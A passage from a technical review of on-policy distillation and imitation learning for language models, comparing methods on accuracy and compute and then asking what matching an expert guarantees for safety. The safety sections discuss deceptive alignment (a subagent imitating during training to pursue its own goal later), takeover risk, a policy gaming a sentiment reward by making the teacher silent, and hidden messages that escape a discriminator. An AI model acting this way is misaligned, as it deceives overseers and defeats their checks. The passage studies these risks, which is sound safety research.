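In principle, each token should also receive credit for later rewards, as in GAIL. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* that current implementations drop those rewards. This reduces noise, but it also removes the penalty for a token that has high probability under the expert but leads the policy into a passage the policy handles badly.

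Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, present training on the model's own responses as a remedy for exposure bias. But if the reward is for single tokens, the policy never gets a complete correction. *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore has the expert write a whole step of the solution. This needs only the expert's text, so it could also work with experts whose probabilities aren't available.

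Jia's *Adversarial Moment-Matching Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) uses an adversary even though the expert's probabilities are known. It trains a network to find differences between the expected values of the policy's tokens and the expert's, on texts from both, and trains the policy to remove those differences instead of minimizing a fixed divergence. The adversary determines which differences matter and isn't needed to estimate $p/q$.

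### Quality and compute

Zhang and colleagues cite MiniLLM and the Qwen3 models as evidence that on-policy distillation clearly outperforms SFT when the expert is much larger than the policy. More recent experiments show that this advantage depends heavily on the choice of expert.

Bao and colleagues distilled between Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The experts had been trained with GRPO on school and competition mathematics, while the policies had received only a basic round of SFT. When expert and policy were the same size, the policy's best accuracy was within half a point of what GRPO achieved directly. Larger experts helped the larger policies, but the 0.5B policy reached 40.8% with a 3B expert and only 37.7% with a 14B one.

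A policy that learned from a smaller expert always surpassed that expert at its peak, though an imitator seemingly should at best match its demonstrator. The policy probably picks up what the expert learned from GRPO before it takes on the expert's weaknesses. In some runs, accuracy later declined while the reward from the expert kept rising, as would be expected if the policy went on to copy a weaker model. Bao and colleagues also report that starting with SFT on a smaller expert's responses did more harm the further the expert lagged behind the policy. Training on the policy's own responses has a clear advantage here because it doesn't force a strong model to write like a weak one. Each figure comes from the checkpoint that scored best on the test problems in a single run, so the peaks are somewhat too high.

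Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, counted arithmetic operations. For a policy with $N$ parameters, GRPO needs about $10N$ operations per generated token, including $6N$ for the update. On-policy distillation adds $2M$ for an expert with $M$ parameters. By the same accounting, SFT needs $6N$ per token, plus a one-time $2M$ for the expert to generate the token. The table applies these counts to a policy with 4 billion parameters.

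| Method | Billions of operations per token |
|---|---|
| SFT on existing text | 24 |
| SFT on a 32B expert's text, average over three passes | 45 |
| GRPO | 40 |
| On-policy distillation, 8B expert | 56 |
| On-policy distillation, 32B expert | 104 |

Liu and colleagues compared distillation with GRPO, not with SFT. Distillation from a larger published Qwen3 model generally did worse. On programming problems, the 4B policy reached 46.4% with GRPO, but with distillation from a 32B expert it peaked at 28.7% after more than a hundred times as much computation. The distilled policies also wrote longer and longer responses until they hit the length limit. Distillation overtook GRPO only on mathematics when the policy wrote a single response per prompt. However, GRPO had a verifier, which is usually unavailable in imitation learning.

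When the expert was instead the same 4B model after GRPO, distillation recovered the expert's accuracy on mathematics with a fiftieth of the computation GRPO had needed, not counting the computation used to produce the expert. When Liu and colleagues used GRPO-trained base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters as experts, the policy reached about the same accuracy as before and fell short of these better experts, so on-policy training didn't remove the limit on what the policy could learn.

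Zhang and colleagues found that SFT works as well as on-policy distillation when the expert is made from the policy itself, although this seems to be the case that should favor distillation most. Distillation is still useful for combining several specialists. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of a model on mathematics and another on programming, then distilled both into a single policy. Including the training of the specialists, this took 42% less computation than GRPO on both subjects together to reach the same accuracy. They didn't test whether SFT on the specialists' responses would have reached that accuracy with even less computation.

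### Where each approach should win

The theory and experiments suggest that training on the model's own responses beats supervised fine-tuning under the following conditions. Response length isn't one of them, because long responses seem to cause problems mainly when the policy can't match the expert.

| | SFT should be enough | Training on the policy's own responses should help |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | The policy can represent it | The policy can't, but the expert's preferences agree with quality |
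| Demonstrations | Many, with any working the policy needs | Few, or answers without working |
| Judging a response | About as hard as writing it | Much easier |
| Policy before training | Rarely writes a good response | Sometimes writes one |

RAL's large win over SFT on multiplication fits the conditions on the expert and the demonstrations. The small policy couldn't represent an expert that gives the product without intermediate steps, and RAL let it work the answer out first. The condition on judging would have predicted a smaller win, since fully checking a product takes about as much arithmetic as finding it.

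SFT's win over RAL on SMILES-to-formula also fits this explanation. Checking a formula means counting the same atoms again, and the policy could apparently produce the formula without intermediate reasoning, though the only evidence for this is SFT's score. A developer could not have predicted from the two tasks which one the model could do in a single step, so the practical way to test representability is to run SFT first.

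GAD's lead over SFT is harder to explain. It was about the same for all three sizes of Qwen model, but it should shrink as the policy grows if it comes from the policy's inability to represent GPT-5-Chat. Perhaps none of the three can represent GPT-5-Chat, or perhaps the lead comes more from longer answers than from better imitation.

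## What matching an expert guarantees about behaviour

Win rates and accuracy describe how a model usually behaves. For safety, we also need to know what it does once in a thousand or once in a million responses. Imitation is appealing here because if a careful expert almost never does something harmful, a good copy of that expert shouldn't either.

### The case for imitation

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. It won't plan to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano nevertheless concluded that the approach is seriously flawed, because real copies are imperfect.

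Imitation was already common in 2016, when Christiano noted in *How common is imitation?* that translation systems copy translators and speech recognition systems copy transcribers. Christiano predicted that the problem with scaling up these methods would be that they stop working, and that developers would then replace or supplement them. Developers now routinely add reinforcement learning after SFT.

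Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make the bolder claim that an advanced imitator of humans very probably wouldn't gain total control over humanity and let it die out. No human has ever gained such control, and very few people would let humanity die out if they did, so a model that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person. They think this puts the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees, and they rebut six arguments to the contrary.

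Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that because people plan, a model that imitates their decisions well should learn something like their planning process, though probably not exactly the right one. For instance, a person might plan a few months ahead while the model infers a planner with no time limit, which could have reasons to seek power that the person lacks. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever planned that ruthlessly, so the data are evidence against such a planner, and that a model clever enough to take over the world could surely tell human planning from optimal planning.

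The reply is convincing where the demonstrations show a difference between the two planners. But both planners might answer a cooking question identically, and the data may not include the situations in which they would act differently. Krueger was also unsure how much the problem matters, since small errors in copying a person may be harmless.

Another argument concerns deceptive alignment. A subagent within a model might imitate people during training so that training doesn't change it, then pursue its own goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a model would also need a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the subagent's only useful job would be to approve that part's output every time. A constant "approve" signal could do this equally well, so training should gradually remove the subagent. They concede that this argument depends on the model's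 architecture and isn't conclusive.

The main argument also has a gap. Nobody has been able to take over the world, so history is poor evidence about what people would do with the chance. A good imitator might never acquire that ability, but then it would be safe partly because it was weak. The conclusion also covers only extinction, and a faithful imitator would still lie and commit fraud, as people do.

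Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider far more dangerous. Adversarial imitation uses reinforcement learning, but it rewards resemblance to the expert, so its target is still the safer one of imitation as long as the discriminator keeps up with the policy. A frozen discriminator is another imperfect reward, as GAD's 1,300-token responses showed. Cohen and Hutter's argument also doesn't cover later training. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) argues that if a language model kept learning after deployment, this ability would come from the added training loop, so the original imitation wouldn't guarantee the safety of what it learned.

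### How much harm a small divergence allows

Suppose the expert does something harmful in a fraction $\epsilon$ of its responses, here one in a million, and the policy does so in a fraction $b$. We can sort all responses into two groups, harmful and harmless. By the data-processing inequality, merging outcomes like this can never increase a KL divergence, because any difference between the group totals was already present in the full distributions. Therefore

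$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\;\ge\;\epsilon\log\frac{\epsilon}{b}+(1-\epsilon)\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-b}$$

With $\epsilon$ this small, the first term is negligible and the second is almost exactly $-\log(1-b)$. If the forward KL is 0.1 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), $b$ can be as high as $1-e^{-0.1}$, or about 9.5%.

For the reverse KL, the two distributions swap places:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\;\ge\;b\log\frac{b}{\epsilon}+(1-b)\log\frac{1-b}{1-\epsilon}$$

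At $b=1.19\%$ the terms are about 0.112 and −0.012, which add up to 0.1. A reverse KL of 0.1 therefore limits the harmful rate to about 1.2%, which is about 12,000 times the expert's rate.

The table shows the highest harmful rate that a divergence of 0.1 nats allows for experts of different reliability.

| Expert's harmful rate | Limit from forward KL | Limit from reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0% | 3.7% |
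| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| 1 in a trillion | 9.5% | 0.47% |
| Never | 9.5% | 0% |

A more careful expert hardly lowers the limit that the forward KL puts on how often the policy does harm. The forward KL averages over the expert's responses, which are almost never harmful, so extra harm by the policy affects it only by slightly lowering the probability of the policy's other responses. The reverse KL is stricter, and it rules out harm completely if the expert never does any. But if the expert sometimes does harm, making it do so a million times less often only cuts the reverse limit from 1.2% to 0.47%.

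These limits can't be tightened without more information, because a policy can reach them exactly by moving probability from the harmless group to the harmful one while keeping the expert's proportions within each group. If the expert gives one harmful response in a million, guaranteeing that the policy gives at most one in 10,000 requires a forward KL over a whole response below about 0.00009 nats, or a reverse KL below about 0.00036 nats.

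For a model trained on human text, developers don't know the forward or reverse KL divergence between the expert and the policy. To get the forward KL from the SFT loss, they would have to subtract the expert's entropy, which they can't calculate from one response per prompt. The reverse KL requires the expert's probability for text that the policy wrote, which is also unknown. A discriminator's estimate of a divergence tends to be too low, so it can't give an upper bound on harm. Even when the expert is a model with known probabilities, rare events are easy to miss. If one in 10,000 of a policy's responses is harmful, a test of 1,000 responses has about a 90% chance of finding none.

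Both divergences are also averages over prompts. If the expert responds harmfully to a prompt once in a million times, a policy that always responds that way has a reverse KL of $\log 10^6$, about 13.8 nats, on that prompt. A policy with an average reverse KL of 0.1 nats could therefore match the expert perfectly on 99.3% of prompts and do harm every time on the other 0.7%. Users who discover those prompts can send them as often as they like. The average also covers only the kinds of prompt the developer measured, so it doesn't limit behaviour on other kinds.

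### Reinforcement learning that starts from an imitator

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) is about new situations. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning usually pulls the policy towards an imitator, and developers hope this will also keep its behaviour close to that of the people the imitator learned from.

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to the imitator but far from the expert. Suppose the expert never does something that the imitator does 1% of the time. The forward KL between them is only 0.01, but a policy identical to the imitator has zero KL from the imitator and infinite KL from the expert. Reinforcement learning can then amplify the imitator's error. If the imitator does something with probability $b$, a policy can do it every time at a KL of $\log(1/b)$ from the imitator. That is 4.4 nats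 for an imitator at the reverse-KL limit of 1.2%, compared with 13.8 nats for the expert that does it one time in a million.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this gets worse in unfamiliar situations for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrations and gives shorter ones more weight. For each explanation, there is another that matches it until some unprecedented event, then switches to maximising reward. The data so far can't distinguish the two. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the second explanation gets at least about a millionth of the first's weight, so a policy that follows the second has a KL divergence of at most about 20 bits (13.9 nats) from the imitator. More demonstrations help only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and this happens extremely slowly.

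Krueger's worry is compatible with the position of Cohen and Hutter, two of the paper's authors, even though this result seems to support Krueger against them. An imitator that gives ruthless planning a one-in-a-million chance will rarely act on it, but reinforcement learning makes that unlikely behaviour common.

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues had the language model Mixtral continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained a policy to write the teacher's lines, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and capped its KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With the 20-nat cap, the policy learned to make the teacher say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model scored each empty reply as neutral, so the policy reliably received half the maximum reward.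 Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because once a few lines were blank, Mixtral also predicted more blanks.

With 10 nats, the policy did the same thing less reliably. A policy that always did something Mixtral does once in 22,000 conversations would be 10 nats from it, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains such a teacher. If they are right, the policy was further from people than from the imitator. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the original model's transcripts to the 10-nat policy's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat policy's in 89%. The experiment shows why a KL of 10 nats is less reassuring than it sounds, though it used only a handful of training runs on one toy task and the only harm was some rude silence.

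The proposed remedy is an imitator that asks for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) had introduced the design earlier. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the expert and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. In the paper's example, an assistant recommends restaurants to fussy clients. The plausible models give one recommendation probabilities from 11% to 44%, so the imitator uses 11%. If the probabilities it gives to all the actions add up to less than 100%, the remainder is the probability that it asks the expert. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

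If the true expert is among the plausible models, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the expert does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL divergence from the expert, so capping the divergence from the imitator also caps the divergence from the expert. That solves the problem in theory, but nobody knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

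Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that events very unlikely under the expert stay unlikely under the imitator alone, but the bound is far too loose to use. For a single choice between two actions, with half the initial belief on the true expert and a caution setting of 0.01, the formula gives an upper bound of about 10,800 on the probability of an event that is one-in-a-million under the expert, even though a probability can't exceed 1.

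### When the closest copy is the worst one

Christiano's objection to mimicry applies even when the expert is harmless. Suppose a person stacks blocks in three seconds, succeeding 95% of the time and knocking them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. We want the robot to stack slowly, but the person never does, so a discriminator would immediately recognise slow stacking as the robot's. The robot therefore resembles the person most when it knocks the blocks over every time.

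Under all three divergences considered here, a robot that stacks slowly is no closer to the expert than one that fails every time. The reverse KL is $\log 20\approx3.0$ for failing every time and infinite for stacking slowly. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.59 for failing and 0.69, its maximum, for stacking slowly. The forward KL is infinite for both.

A small language model could end up in the same position. If a stronger model solves most problems in one line and occasionally blunders, while the small one needs a page of working, the small one may look most like the expert when it blunders. RARO and RAL avoid this by hiding the working from the discriminator, which is like judging the robot only by whether the tower stands. Someone still has to decide which differences the discriminator should ignore. Christiano suggested letting the human expert use AI tools while demonstrating, which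 would help with tasks that people do badly. He also suggested falling back on maximising some measure of success, but that gives up the guarantee about behaviour that made imitation attractive.

### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Demonstrations don't settle what the expert wants, as the maze with the blocked passage illustrated, so a developer can't simply learn the expert's goal from them and have the policy pursue it directly. Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that we can assign any value to each state and still find a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly.

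For a single response, this freedom in the reward is mostly harmless, because it only moves reward between tokens or adds a constant for each prompt. It matters more in conversation, where the user's replies are part of the environment. Suppose an expert often asks a clarifying question before answering. The reward might be for asking or for the better answer that usually follows, since both fit the demonstrations. A policy trained to value asking will keep doing it even with users who ignore questions.

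Demonstrations alone also don't show whether training harder on a learned reward will improve the model. Suppose the expert gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and the reward is the expert's log-probability. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the best policy also gives A 70% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, the odds of A are raised to the tenth power, and the best policy gives A 99.98% of the time. This is an improvement if B was a slip. If both answers were fine, the model has lost variety, and if A is a common mistake, the model now makes it almost always.

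Cao and colleagues also showed that demonstrations from the same expert in two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity, determining the reward up to a constant. For a conversational model, that would mean recording the expert with different kinds of users. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable given various kinds of data, and when the differences between those rewards matter for the intended use.

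Adversarial imitation works despite the ambiguity because it never needs the true reward. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* makes this point about a 2004 predecessor of GAIL, whose inventors called their classifier a reward function but stressed that it need not be the expert's actual reward. The ambiguity becomes a problem when someone reuses the discriminator to train a different model.

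### Copied faults and missing facts

A perfect imitator makes the expert's mistakes at the expert's rate. If one in a million of the expert's responses is harmful, a popular model that imitates it perfectly might write a billion responses, including about a thousand harmful ones. Filtering the demonstrations reduces faults that someone can recognise, but faults that nobody thought to look for stay at their original rate. If 10% of demonstrations contain a recognisable fault and the filter removes nine tenths of those, about 1.1% of the remaining demonstrations still contain it.

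Good demonstrations can also teach a model to state things it can't know, if the expert had information the model lacks. For example, a doctor reads a blood test and writes "Her iron is low, so I'm prescribing a supplement." The model's prompt describes the patient but leaves out the test. If 30% of such patients have low iron, a perfect imitator says so 30% of the time, at random, and states the wrong result for 42% of patients. Its text has the same distribution as the doctor's given the prompt, so the ideal discriminator outputs ½. RAL's grant abstracts have this problem because they report preliminary findings when the prompt gives only a title.

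Christiano didn't expect extra inputs to cause serious trouble, since the model can predict what the person would do given the information it has. That works for one action, but *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed why it fails over a sequence. The words "her iron is low" are good evidence about the patient when a doctor writes them, but no evidence when the model does. A model trained to continue doctors' notes still treats its own words as a finding and prescribes accordingly, an error the paper calls a delusion.

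Showing the test result to the discriminator but not the model doesn't stop the model from guessing. The discriminator can then reject wrong guesses, but it will also reject "I haven't seen the test", because the doctor never wrote that. If the reward is $D$, the model gets some reward whenever a guess happens to be right, but none for honestly admitting that it hasn't seen the test.

The straightforward remedy is to put the test result in the prompt. Where that's impossible, developers can collect demonstrations from experts who see only what the model will see, and who therefore write that they don't know. Ortega and colleagues propose stopping the model from treating its own actions as evidence, which it can learn if the expert corrects it on text it wrote itself. This method is close to DAgger and needs an expert available during training.

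### What a discriminator can miss

Suppose a policy matches the expert except that it does harm at one of the limits calculated above. If it does harm in 9.5% of its responses, even an ideal discriminator, shown equal numbers of responses from the policy and the expert, would identify the source correctly only 54.8% of the time. At 1.2%, the discriminator's accuracy would be 50.6%. Both accuracies are close enough to the 50% expected by chance to suggest near-perfect imitation, so accuracy close to chance is weak evidence of safety.

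Real discriminators also miss differences that take a lot of computation to check. A model can copy a poem after reading it once, but a discriminator may have to compare the copy with every published poem to notice. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* considers a more worrying case, in which the imitator's text contains hidden messages that the discriminator can't detect. And if a developer restricts the discriminator to a few features, as in PARED, it misses differences in everything else.

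Over its two adversarial passes, a GAD policy generates roughly three million responses, so a fault that occurs once in 10,000 responses would appear about 300 times. Retraining helps with such a fault only if the discriminator can detect it, even with a store of old responses like VARL's.

The Arbital article suggests scoring the imitator by the probability it gives to the human's answer, as SFT does. This penalizes hidden messages without having to detect them, because any probability the imitator gives them is taken from the human's answer. But a model that hides a message in 1% of its responses, and otherwise matches the expert, raises its loss by only 0.01 nats per response, which a developer would struggle to notice.
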